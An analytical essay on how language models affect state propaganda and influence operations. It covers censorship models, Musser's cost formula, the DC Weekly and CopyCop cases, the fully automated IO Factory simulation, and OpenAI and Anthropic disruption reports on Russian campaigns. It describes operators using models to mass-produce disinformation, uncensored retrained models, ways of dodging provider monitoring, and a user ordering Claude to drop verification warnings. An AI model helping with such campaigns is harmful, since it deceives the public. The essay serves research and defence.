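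The historian Yuval Noah Harari had argued that AI could turn dictatorships' centralisation of information from a handicap into an advantage. Farrell and his co-authors replied that it might do the opposite. A system that learns from what frightened citizens say and what ambitious officials report will repeat their distortions, and few people in an autocracy can safely point out the errors.

Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, later described these as "plausibility claims" and welcomed Eddie Yang's test of a similar argument. Yang, then a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and scored them with a political-sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company. According to Yang's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI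 boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), AI censored less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression. People who have learned to censor themselves do not provide examples of what they might say in a crisis. Adding more censored posts to the training data barely improved accuracy.

However, adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter helped considerably. This partly supports the asymmetry argument, because a censor can collect uncensored speech from open societies and use it to recognise dissent at home. Language models probably make this easier, because a censor can start with a model already trained on text from much of the world, including many kinds of criticism of governments.

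Better software would not fix everything that keeps a ruler uninformed. In the formal model of *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but worsens the consequences of losing power later. The dictator then cares more about loyalty than competence when choosing subordinates, which makes bad decisions more likely. None of this depends on how well the state can read social media.

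The objection shows that closure has drawbacks for autocrats, which weakens any claim that they gain from it overall. It is much less reassuring for open societies. Farrell, Newman and Wallace attribute the invasion of Ukraine partly to Putin's misjudgement of Ukrainian morale and of his own army, a mistake that harmed Russia's neighbours as well as Russians. A government can also badly misjudge its own citizens and still run a competent campaign of fake accounts abroad.

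### Chatbots as a threat to censors

In an essay for CEPA, a Washington think tank, Ben Dubow expected that chatbots, which write each answer afresh, would give censors more trouble than search engines or social media had. He reasoned that models trained mostly on text from democracies would describe the Tiananmen massacre, or call Russia's invasion of Ukraine a "war" when the Kremlin insisted on "special military operation". He thought people who relied on these chatbots for everyday tasks would be inclined to believe them.

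Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, took nearly the opposite view in a 2023 opinion article for The Hill, *Generative AI could be an authoritarian breakthrough in brainwashing*. They thought generative AI would do the most harm inside autocracies, because the propaganda China and Russia aim at open societies is only a small fraction of what they aim at their own people.

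China's experience so far supports Drexel and Withers on this point. Dubow's prediction depends on people having an uncensored chatbot to ask, and in China the easily available ones refuse many political questions while the best-known foreign ones are hard to reach. Dubow may still be right about autocracies that neither build their own models nor restrict foreign ones. Drexel and Withers also give a reason to doubt the usual emphasis on flooding other countries. If most propaganda stays at home, where the state controls its reach, a tool that makes propaganda cheaper should have its largest effect there.

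### Correction, and flooding from within

Open societies can notice that someone is manipulating them and change course. Walker's best case is the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, which made a deal with a Shanghai media group in 2014 and agreed that its Mandarin service would drop news that Beijing might dislike. The corporation's own journalists objected, other media reported the story, and within a year new executives had restored the news. After academics protested, Cambridge University Press also restored articles it had removed.

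But correction is neither automatic nor complete. Two months after the Cambridge dispute, the publisher Springer Nature announced that it had blocked hundreds of articles on its Chinese-language site under Chinese pressure. In the Democracy Paradox interview *Christopher Walker Revisits Sharp Power* (2026), Walker said that as some democracies became warier of China's Confucius Institutes, which teach Chinese language and culture on foreign campuses, the institutes shifted from northern to southern Europe and grew in Latin America and the Balkans.

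These successes also involved institutions whose staff could complain and whose managers could reverse a decision. A network of fake accounts has no journalists inside it to object, so correction depends on platforms and outside investigators finding the network.

Goldsmith and Russell doubt that publicity always helps. They argue that when the US government publicly blamed a foreign state for hacking it but responded weakly, other states learned that American defences were poor and that attacking carried little risk. This seems less worrying for fake accounts than for stolen data, because a fake account loses most of its value once readers learn who writes its posts, while stolen files remain useful to the thief after the theft is known.

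Another objection is that much of the flooding in open societies comes from their own citizens, companies and governments. During the First World War, the US government's Committee on Public Information had more than 150,000 workers promoting the war, according to Wu. American judges later began to protect dissidents from prosecution, but they did not examine the propaganda campaign. In 2017 someone used the stolen identities of more than 100,000 people to submit automated comments to the Federal Communications Commission, all opposing rules that required internet providers to treat traffic equally. Farrell, Newman and Wallace blame bogus comments in that dispute on contractors working for large telecommunications companies.

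Farrell and Schneier want democracies to consider domestic attacks on common knowledge just as threatening as foreign ones. That follows from their theory, since a false claim about the vote count does the same damage whoever makes it. Foreign and domestic attackers can also work together, so Farrell and Schneier also recommend making political funding more transparent.

Domestic flooding weakens the claim that authoritarian states are the ones who gain, though it does not make foreign flooding harmless. Language models lower costs for every lobby and political party too. In the attention example, 1,000 planted items from a domestic industry would compete with 1,000 from a foreign government for the same reader, so total deception would rise while the foreign government's share fell. This would hurt a state that wants Americans to believe something in particular, but it might suit one that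 only wants them to trust each other less, since domestic deception could also reduce that trust.

### Operations in the other direction

Democracies have also used covert propaganda. During the Second World War the British journalist Sefton Delmer produced radio broadcasts designed to manipulate German listeners, and democracies have run similar campaigns in the age of social media. For covert propaganda, at least, Walker was wrong to write in 2018 that "only one side seems to be competing" as authoritarian states contested democracy's ideas.

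In August 2022 Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory described a set of fake accounts that had promoted American interests for almost five years, mainly to readers in Central Asia and the Middle East. The accounts criticised Russia, China and Iran. Twitter and Meta had removed them, and Meta later linked its part of the network to people associated with the US military. Most of the posts got no more than a handful of likes or retweets.

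Reuters exposed a more troubling campaign in June 2024. From 2020 to 2021, the US military had used fake accounts, many of them posing as Filipinos, to discredit the Covid-19 vaccine that China was supplying to the Philippines. The military also told Muslims elsewhere that Chinese vaccines might contain pork products. A senior defence official acknowledged to Reuters that the military had secretly disparaged China's vaccine.

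The Philippine campaign supports one part of the asymmetry argument and undermines another. Open social media let a foreign government pose as local people, which fits the argument, but that government was a democracy. Openness exposes a country to every foreign state with a reason to deceive its people, including allies.

Other operations targeted closed societies directly. In March 2024 Reuters reported that President Trump had authorised the CIA in 2019 to use false identities on Chinese social media to spread criticism of Xi Jinping's government. Reuters could not establish what effect this had.

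In October 2025 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described an operation it named PRISONBREAK, in which more than 50 fake accounts on X encouraged Iranians to overthrow their government, partly with AI-generated videos. When Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran in June 2025, the network posted a fabricated video of the attack, apparently while the bombing was still going on, and some news organisations mistook it for real footage. Citizen Lab thought the most likely operator was an Israeli government agency or a contractor working under its close supervision. The network seems to have attracted little genuine engagement, though some posts received tens of thousands of views.

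Exile groups take part as well. Anthropic reported an operation inside Iran that was aligned with the Mujahedin-e Khalq (MEK), an Iranian opposition group in exile.

Legal restraint, another American handicap on Goldsmith and Russell's list, evidently did not prevent the US campaigns, in which the military spent years posing as foreigners online. American law forbids the CIA to run covert operations intended to influence politics or public opinion in the United States, and Goldsmith and Russell reasonably expected this to limit what the agency could do abroad, since online propaganda can easily reach Americans.

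Walker judges whether an activity counts as sharp power by its effects, and in the 2026 interview he called it "deeply inadvisable" for democracies to try to sideline voices. By that standard, the vaccine campaign looks much like the conduct he criticises in China and Russia, although he did not discuss the campaign.

These cases disprove the claim that covert influence runs only one way, but they do not show that it is equally easy in both directions. Iran blocks X, so PRISONBREAK could reach people inside the country only if they had a VPN or saw the material elsewhere, while the American accounts could reach Filipinos on platforms Filipinos already used. Iran can also cut nearly all foreign traffic, as it did in January 2026, and accept the damage to its own economy. A democracy facing a similar attack would have to find and remove the accounts one network at a time.

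## How much cheaper do language models make propaganda?

Language models have made text very cheap to produce, but an influence operation also has to pay for choosing the message, putting it where people will see it, and reporting to whoever ordered the work. The total saving depends on how much of its budget the operation used to spend on writing.

### Which jobs a model takes over

People mostly still choose the themes of propaganda written with language models, judging by the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September report. A Kenyan operator had already settled on the messages before having Claude produce political posts in batches of exactly 50. The operator wanted volume and a spontaneous tone from Claude.

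Language models save the most labour in writing and translating. An operation that Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 fake news sites. It sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite slants for different readers. Inventing reporters for the bylines added almost nothing to the cost.

Posting is harder to automate. A technology company in Istanbul used Claude to build a platform that ran about a thousand fake X accounts, aimed mainly at Malaysian voters. The software cut the work of managing the accounts, but the company still had to obtain them and keep X from detecting them.

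Propaganda operations also use models for office work. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic had Claude score articles by a radio station's staff and recommend whom to dismiss. The user in OpenAI's case about Japan's prime minister wanted help with status reports.

These cases show which jobs a model can do, but not how much labour a typical operation saves.

### A model of the costs

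Before ChatGPT, experts disagreed about whether automation would save propagandists anything. *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, reported that a person working with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could write credible targeted messages in minutes. Sceptics replied that people would have to check the output, and that human propagandists were already cheap.

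*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) uses a formula to estimate how much cheaper language models make propaganda. A writer who earns w dollars an hour and produces L posts an hour costs w/L dollars per post. Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour from job adverts and press reports about Russian operations. These ranges give an average cost of $0.44 per post.

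If a model drafts the posts and a person approves them, three more quantities matter:

- α is how many times faster a person can generate and review a post than write one, so the person gets through αL posts an hour.
- IC is the inference cost, the price of having the model generate one post.
- p is the share of the model's posts that the operator can use, perhaps after a light edit.

The model is cheaper whenever

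(w/(αL) + IC) / p < w/L

The left side is the cost of generating and reviewing one draft, divided by p because the operator also pays for the drafts it discards. Since IC is tiny compared with wages, the condition is roughly α > 1/p. If only one draft in four is usable, reviewing has to be at least four times as fast as writing.

Nobody had measured α for propagandists, so Musser borrowed a range of 2 to 10 from studies of programmers and ran the formula with 10,000 random combinations of values. On average, the model began to pay for itself once 25% of its drafts were usable, with a 95% range of 12% to 51%. With 75% usable, text costs fell by about two-thirds, saving around $3 million over a campaign of 10 million posts, with a range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

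The figures for human output are especially unreliable. A reporter who got a job offer from the Russian outfit Cyber Front Z in 2022 learned that staff had to write 200 comments a shift. But *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* puts the output of the Internet Research Agency's 400 people at almost 1,000 pieces a week at the height of the 2016 campaign, which is two or three per person each week. The lower count probably leaves out most of what the staff wrote.

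### What the saving looks like with posting included

A simpler version of the calculation uses round numbers. A writer earns $10 an hour and produces five items an hour, so each costs $2.00. A reviewer on the same wage checks 40 drafts an hour, at $0.25 each, and generating a draft costs $0.002. If half the drafts are usable, each usable item costs ($0.25 + $0.002) / 0.5, or about $0.50.

Musser's formula leaves out the cost of accounts and distribution, though he notes that keeping up a large set of fake accounts often costs more than writing for them. Adding $1 an item for this, purely as an illustration, changes the picture:

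| | Human writer | Model, half the drafts usable | Model, all drafts usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | $2.00 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| Saving on text | | 75% | 87% |
| Text plus $1 for accounts and placement | $3.00 | $1.50 | $1.25 |
| Saving overall | | 50% | 58% |

Even if the text cost nothing, the total cost in this example would fall by only 67%. If accounts and placement cost $8 an item, using the model would save just 15% when half its drafts are usable.

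This matters for the asymmetry argument because a government's posting costs depend on who runs the platform. At home, on platforms that answer to the state, posting may cost almost nothing, and the operation keeps nearly the whole 75%. Abroad, it has to keep replacing accounts that hostile platforms remove. This is another reason to expect, as Drexel and Withers did, that cheap text will matter most at home.

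A lower cost per post doesn't always mean lower spending. The officials in Zhanggong wrote their posts as part of their ordinary jobs, so a model would have saved them time but not necessarily saved the district money. Musser adds that an agency whose status depends on how many people it employs may have good reason not to automate.

A campaign can also use its supporters' real accounts instead of fake ones. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes apps that send supporters a message to post under their own names. A model rewords the message for each person so that the posts don't match. The paper calls this "cyborg propaganda". One such product, LogiVote, has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. The rewording is nearly free, but the campaign still needs thousands of willing people, and a domestic party is much more likely to have them than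 a foreign government.

### Prices in 2026

Musser's figures used GPT-4, for which OpenAI was charging $60 per million tokens. A token is a short fragment of text, and he allowed 40 for a social media post. In October 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, a better model, cost $0.50 per million output tokens, according to Costbench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing*. That is 1/120 of the GPT-4 price. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered its V4 Flash model for $0.28.

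In the worked example, cutting the generation cost from $0.002 to nothing lowers the cost of a usable item by less than half a cent, because nearly all the remaining cost is the reviewer's time.

The model's price matters far more if nobody reviews the posts. By Musser's average estimate, human writers would charge $4.4 million for 10 million posts. GPT-4 would have generated them for $24,000 in 2023, and GPT-6 Luna would do it for $200, plus about $500 if each post needed 500 tokens of instructions. Musser thought most campaigns would still want a person to check the text, except those that aim only to distract, where the quality of any one post matters little. These exceptions include a good deal of flooding.

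Models have probably also become more reliable since 2023. *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) gave three models 1,000 thesis statements and asked for propaganda articles. A trained classifier labeled 99% of the articles from GPT-4o as propaganda, 99% from Mistral Small 3 and 77% from Llama 3.1. These rates are only a rough guide to p, since an article can be obvious propaganda and still get facts wrong or use the wrong slang for its readers.

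Providers can raise the cost again by banning accounts, and by training models to refuse, which lowers p. Musser calculated that if propagandists could use only a monitored model, a 10% chance of detection per output would eliminate the saving. But if they can switch to an unmonitored open-weight model that is 90% as reliable, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of a campaign of 10 million posts. He also gives $740,000 for a case where the two models are even closer in reliability, but that looks like an error, because his formula yields about $100,000.

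With open-weight models available, propagandists have little reason to train their own. Musser found that spending $4.6 million to train a model would pay off only after about 410 million posts. King and colleagues estimated that the whole Chinese state produced roughly that many in a year, but many separate offices wrote those posts, and none would have recovered the investment alone.

### A propaganda site before and after

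The best real-world test comes from DC Weekly, a fake American news site in a pro-Russian network. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected nearly everything the site published before the BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023. They compared 22,889 articles from April to November of that year.

Until 20 September, the site copied stories from other outlets, mainly the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and changed little beyond replacing the outlet's name with its own. From that day the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories elsewhere, now mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. The operators carelessly published one article with a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Other notes revealed instructions to use a cynical tone towards NATO and to favour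 Republicans. Some included a score out of 100 for the source story's importance, so the operators were apparently using the model to help choose stories as well as rewrite them.

The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level after the change. Output had slowed in the two months before the change, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before the slowdown as their baseline.

This is weaker evidence about writing costs than it looks. DC Weekly had been copying and pasting, which is about the cheapest way to fill a page, so the model can't have saved much on writers. It did let the operators publish text that a search would not trace to another site, and give mainstream stories the slant they wanted. Wack and colleagues had no information about the site's running costs, and they acknowledge that something else may have changed inside the operation at the same time.

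The researchers also report that the site covered a broader range of subjects. They used a statistical model to sort the text into 28 topics and estimate each article's mix of them. They then measured the spread of each mix by its entropy, which is zero for an article on a single topic and rises as an article covers more topics more evenly. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. But this measures variety within articles, so a site that ran one article on each of the 28 topics would score zero.

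The researchers also used a second method, scoring articles from June and October for mentions of particular subjects. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime. Both increases remained after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. The switch to Fox News as a source could explain much of the increases, although the model made Fox News usable as a source.

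To test persuasion, researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the site started using a language model and ten published after. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with their main claim. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was negligible, and readers found the site equally credible in both cases. This is a respectable result for the model, because the older articles were professional copy from real outlets. The experiment didn't measure how many people would have come across the articles on their own.

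### What researchers expected in 2023

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein et al., January 2023), a joint report by OpenAI, CSET and the Stanford Internet Observatory, predicts changes to the actors behind influence operations, their behaviour and their content. The predictions are based partly on a workshop with 30 experts.

| | Prediction | Evidence by late 2026 |
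|---|---|---|
| Actors | More, and more varied, propagandists | Supported by one-person operations in Kenya and Bangladesh |
| Actors | Hired firms become more important | Plausible, but the trade was already growing |
| Behaviour | Campaigns get bigger | Supported by DC Weekly |
| Behaviour | Existing tactics, such as testing messages on several platforms, get cheaper | Little public evidence |
| Behaviour | New tactics, such as live one-to-one chat | Came true |
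| Content | Messages become more credible and persuasive | No improvement at DC Weekly |
| Content | Propaganda becomes harder to discover | Mixed |

The prediction about chat came true in the operation aligned with the Iranian exile group MEK. Its operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate him, and hold live conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know it wasn't him. Talking to people one at a time used to be among the most expensive ways to spread propaganda.

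There was good reason to predict that language models would make propaganda harder to discover. Investigators often caught fake accounts because they posted the same text, and a model can word every post differently. *Amplification to Synthesis* (2026) compares data from 2016 and 2024 and finds the expected shift from bulk repetition to more varied and targeted text, but says it cannot show that AI caused it. Operators have also exposed themselves in new ways. DC Weekly published its own instructions to the model, and LKM's supposedly independent sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Operators who use a provider's model also let the provider see the campaign as they build it.

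Goldstein and colleagues listed several things they could not foresee, including when easy tools for generating text would reach the public. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, weeks before they published.

### Stored instructions and whole campaigns

Someone using a chatbot usually has to explain the task again in each new conversation. An *agent*, a model connected to software that lets it carry out a series of steps, can keep its instructions in files and reuse them. Anthropic found operators storing political doctrine, banned words and lists of approved sources this way, and loading them almost unchanged in hundreds of sessions. The operator then has to write the instructions only once. With the same files, several people can also produce consistent material without coordinating or even knowing each other.

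Language models let very small teams do a lot. One person, whom Anthropic linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, ran five lines of work against the Muslim Brotherhood, including a network of about 300 fake accounts and ghostwritten testimony for the UN Human Rights Council. In Bangladesh, a single operator used a program that had Claude write fake news in batches of 15 headlines and three full stories, with little supervision. A second program scheduled the finished videos. He produced at least 300 stories, but Anthropic found no sign of an audience beyond the channels that posted them.

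The MEK-aligned network could have worked in the same hands-off way, since its agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session. But it kept a committee to approve material and editors who passed corrections up to managers. An organisation that cares what is published on its behalf will keep paying for review, which is most of the remaining cost.

Researchers have now automated an entire campaign, though only in a simulation. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) built an artificial social network with 10,000 simulated civilians and 1,000 operator accounts, all run by Gemma 4 31B, a mid-sized open-weight model from Google. The campaign went through ten phases, from studying the audience and devising narratives to posting, amplifying and evaluating the results, and no person wrote any of the posts. A "manager" agent followed progress and sent the operators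 private guidance.

Each scenario ran 13 times with the operators and 13 times without. Compared with the runs without operators, the campaign raised the civilians' trust in Russia and their support for eating insects by 0.13 points each on a scale from 0 to 10, and lowered their trust in public institutions by 0.34. A further run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators showed that the system works at that size.

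Olejnik and colleagues say that these numbers do not estimate real-world persuasion. A formula chosen in advance turned each exposure into a change of opinion by multiplying factors such as the civilian's trust in the source and another model's rating of how persuasive the post was. The experiment does show that an open-weight model can plan and run every stage of a campaign. It is less informative about cost, because the operators got their accounts for free. Those accounts made up one in eleven on the network, and the researchers left platform moderation, which would remove some of them, to future work.

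## How have Russian operations used language models?

Investigators have not yet described a real Russian campaign that runs itself as the simulated one did. In the cases they have published, people choose the targets and the message, and use a model for some of the other work. In 2024, OpenAI disrupted a group of covert operations that included Doppelganger, a Russian network that used AI to translate and repackage articles. Ben Nimmo, quoted by LAist, said the operators had not given up human writing for AI but were "mixing the two".

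### Mass-produced news sites

Storm-1516 is the Russian case that looks most like an automated flood. It spreads invented or slanted news, largely through CopyCop, a network of websites that pose as news outlets. CopyCop's French sites imitated outlets including Le Monde and the public broadcaster France Télévisions. Insikt Group, the research arm of the security company Recorded Future, thinks John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who lives in Moscow, very likely operates CopyCop with support from Russian military intelligence. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, has also investigated Storm-1516.

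*Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) compares 2,646 articles that 84 of these sites published between December 2024 and December 2025 with 2,385 articles on similar subjects from the newspaper group SIPA Ouest-France. The campaign had also imitated the group's main paper, and four of the co-authors work for the group.

The operators' carelessness provides the best evidence of how the sites worked. On 50 of the 84 sites, at least one article contained leftovers from the model's instructions or from its replies to them. An automated search flagged 238 articles in all, about 9% of the collection:

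- In 115 articles the model commented on its own task, for example by noting that the original story did not mention President Macron.
- In 81 it adopted a persona, usually an expert with more than 30 years of experience.
- In 42 there were stray pieces of English.

These counts are approximate because the search relied on a single language model and nobody checked its results against human judgements. Some of the English may also have an innocent explanation. One of the paper's examples, an invitation to subscribe and get the latest posts by email, is standard wording in WordPress sign-up boxes.

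One article, about Jeffrey Epstein, went online with the model's report on a ten-point checklist still attached. The instructions were to extract the source article, rewrite it in French, and change the wording while keeping the substance and the people. The model also had to remove references to other media, condemn Macron, President Zelensky and Ukraine's military leaders, and speak well of Putin. If the source mentioned French economic problems, the model had to focus on them. This source didn't, so the model marked that instruction as not applicable, but it still added some economic criticism of Macron. Another article absurdly accused Macron's government of worsening an already critical economic situation by ignoring thefts of expensive bicycles.

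The rest of the collection is roughly what such a checklist would produce. Quoted sentences made up 11% of the average article, compared with 32% in the newspapers, as one would expect if the operators told the model to strip out other media. But propaganda may quote less than journalism whether a person or a model writes it. An earlier study of different propaganda sites, which VIGINUM identified in 2023, also found poor sourcing. About 10% of the articles in the collection shared more than half their sentences with another article in it, compared with 2.5% for the newspapers.

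### Which model wrote the articles?

VIGINUM concluded that the sites used generative AI but named no model. Insikt Group attributed the articles to uncensored versions of Llama 3, a family of open-weight models from Meta, running on the operators' own machines. It listed three likely candidates, including two that other developers had retrained to stop refusing requests.

Icard and colleagues tested this with a method called RAIDAR. It assumes that a model asked to rewrite a text will change machine-written text less than human-written text, because the machine-written version is already close to the wording a model would choose. They scored each rewrite as

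1 − d/L

where d is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the original into the rewrite, and L is the length of the longer version. If both versions are about 1,000 characters long and differ by 300 changes, the score is 0.7. A higher score means less editing. Seven models each rewrote the articles with seven different prompts, and the researchers averaged the scores.

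If a Llama 3 model had written the propaganda, the three Llama candidates should have edited it less than they edited the newspaper articles. All three did, but so did Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, and Zephyr, which is built on Mistral 7B. Nobody had suspected either model, and Mistral 7B showed the largest difference. Qwen 2, a Chinese model, showed no significant difference, and Google's Gemma 2 edited the propaganda more than the newspaper articles.

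The mixed results answer the objection that the propaganda was merely plainer text that needed less rewriting, because all seven models should then have edited it less. But the test responded most strongly to a model that was not suspected, so it cannot single out Llama. All seven models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and the one the operators used may not have been among them. Icard and colleagues say that their results support the Llama 3 hypothesis and may also point to Mistral. The case for Llama in particular still depends mainly on Insikt Group's investigation.

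Neither family would have required an account that a provider could close, like the GPT-3 account DC Weekly used. Defenders could still target the websites, and all 84 have shut down.

### An institute with borrowed experts

Other Russian operators put more effort into inventing a respectable source. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a self-styled "expert community" whose website gave an address in Israel. The site listed among its experts Francis Fukuyama, Noam Chomsky and at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. None of the three from the Council had heard of the institute, according to the Council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*.

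OpenAI checked a sample of 36 articles linked to these experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Some had the wrong author. The institute took one article from the Migration Policy Institute, whose writers included Kate Hooper, and credited it to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry, with her photograph, possibly because someone confused the two names.

The copied research gave the site some authority, which could make the institute's own "sovereignty index" and country reports more credible. The index presented Russia favourably, although one report gave the United States the world's highest score but then accused President Trump of surrendering some autonomy on a visit to Beijing. The reports on France, Germany and the European Union were openly hostile.

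OpenAI's models produced none of these articles or reports. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write social media posts promoting the site and replies asking Substack writers to follow the institute. They told it to remove any linguistic sign that they were Russian. They were less careful elsewhere. An article on Germany mentioned "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light instead of the German *Ampel*. A related Telegram channel, American Observer, promised readers "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

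OpenAI thinks the accounts very likely originated in Russia, but it has not named an agency or company behind them. A few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and submitted articles for it. It is unclear whether they knew about the operators in Russia.

### Researchers who did not know their employer

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described the Social Research Center, a front organization with real employees. It presented itself as a platform for studying the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. Russian operators apparently controlled it through an invented woman called Mia Clark, and OpenAI named the operation "Dark Clark" after her.

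The operators used Clark's name to hire researchers in Latin America, pay their salaries and direct their work, according to Lautman (2026) in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*. OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre. Much of this work appeared to be original research by employees who acted in good faith and did not know they were serving a Russian operation, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

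The operators also ran more conventional hoaxes, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Posing as education officials in Lima, they emailed Peruvian schools instructions to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom Russian propaganda uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. The operators told their superiors that some schools had complied and sent photographs. OpenAI did confirm that Peruvian and Polish media then ran stories about the events and that a Polish member of the European Parliament responded.

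Russian operatives used ChatGPT mainly for paperwork. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) describes them using it to update their bosses. *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material. The exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online and prompted official denials.

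These internal reports are valuable because operators rarely describe their work to outsiders. They are also unreliable, since the operators sometimes exaggerated their successes or took credit for events they had nothing to do with. The claim about the schools therefore deserves more caution than the published articles.

The same problem affects attribution. OpenAI found signs that the operation was connected to Politology, also called La Compania, a network of political operatives that grew out of the businesses of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. In February 2026 the journalism network Forbidden Stories reported, from leaked documents, that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, had taken over Politology. Dark Clark's operators claimed credit for stunts that others had linked to Politology, such as a false story that Argentina's President Javier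 Milei had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, but they could have been claiming other people's work. They also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology, which its members might not need to do. OpenAI could not determine whether Politology was behind the operation.

### Commentary for export

Two cases in OpenAI's February report involve commentary that Russian operators apparently produced for other outlets and accounts to publish. OpenAI called the first "Fish Food" because it supplied text to Rybar, a pro-Kremlin network on Telegram and X whose name means "fisherman". The link to Rybar is fairly strong, since the generated text appeared on Rybar's channels and website.

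The operation's main user also used ChatGPT to write batches of short comments in English, which appeared on accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. OpenAI could not tell how the comments reached these accounts. Rybar might run the accounts secretly, or it might supply the comments to people who run their own. The accounts also seem to have posted material that did not come from OpenAI's models.

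The same user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could sell. These included managing social media accounts, running an "investigative journalism" site about Africa, and placing paid articles in French-language media. Another document proposed an election interference team, apparently for an African country, with local agents and large public events. Notes on Madagascar suggested inflaming protests. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. That would buy more than a trillion tokens at GPT-6 Luna's price, so very little of it can have been meant for generating text. OpenAI found no sign in Africa that anyone had bought these services.

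In the second case, "No Bell", a single user wrote long articles and social media posts about African politics with ChatGPT. The user usually wrote prompts in English but sometimes pasted a manager's Russian-language instructions, including edits and detailed comments on drafts. OpenAI began investigating after a tip from Meta and thinks the account probably originated in Russia. It has not identified the manager's employer.

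Many of the articles appeared on African news websites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly held a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in Norway's national research database or the university's library. The photograph that accompanied some articles matched a St Petersburg law student's old profile on a Russian networking site. Godsin's name was on 53 articles, including one that accused the German arms company Rheinmetall of using a South African subsidiary to evade export controls and another that praised Russia's presence in the Central African Republic.

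The name "No Bell" comes from an article that argued for giving Angola's president the Nobel Peace Prize. The user told ChatGPT that the article was meant to annoy President Trump's team. The user asked for text without em-dashes to hide the use of AI. Somebody also deleted the dashes from an article published in Ghana, which garbled its sentences.

Russian-language prompts alone are weak evidence that the Kremlin is involved. In a third case from the February report, Russian-speaking users and a hired operator in Pakistan generated comments defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. They ran Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets and attacked the local edition of *Rolling Stone*, which had reported on him. Their methods closely resembled No Bell's, but they were concerned with one man's court case, and OpenAI did not link them to any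 government.

### Inside state newsrooms

Anthropic banned four accounts that had used Claude to produce material for Russian state media, including Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT. It attributes the work to these outlets with high confidence, partly because it matched Claude's output to material they published. One post on Sputnik Africa's X account was identical to the generated text.

A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news, opinion polls and opposition politicians' posts into Russian-language articles. Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and RIA Novosti published the articles, and other outlets repeated the stories, so it looked as though several newsrooms had confirmed them independently. The former editor also spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025.

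A contractor supervised by a Sputnik presenter wrote Spanish articles from Telegram posts for Sputnik's Latin American service. The contractor also supplied a Telegram channel that claimed to be independent. An employee of a state-owned outlet used Claude to prepare headlines, captions and voiceover scripts from newswires, Defence Ministry statements and SVR material. At least some of what Claude prepared went on air.

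Much of this is propaganda that a state broadcaster publishes under its own name. The deceptive parts are the supposedly independent channel and the circular confirmation. In one case, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as fact. Anthropic does not know how much of the outlets' output involved Claude.

In the Central African Republic, the Russian-speaking operator in Bangui who had used Claude to score the staff of a local radio station, Radio Lengo Songo, also directed what it broadcast. All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project, has reported that the Wagner Group created and funded the station. The operator supplied topics and talking points that favoured Russia and attacked France, and used Claude to turn them into scripts, graphics and posts that looked like the work of Central African journalists. The Russians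 also offered places on a Sputnik training programme in exchange for airtime on the national broadcaster.

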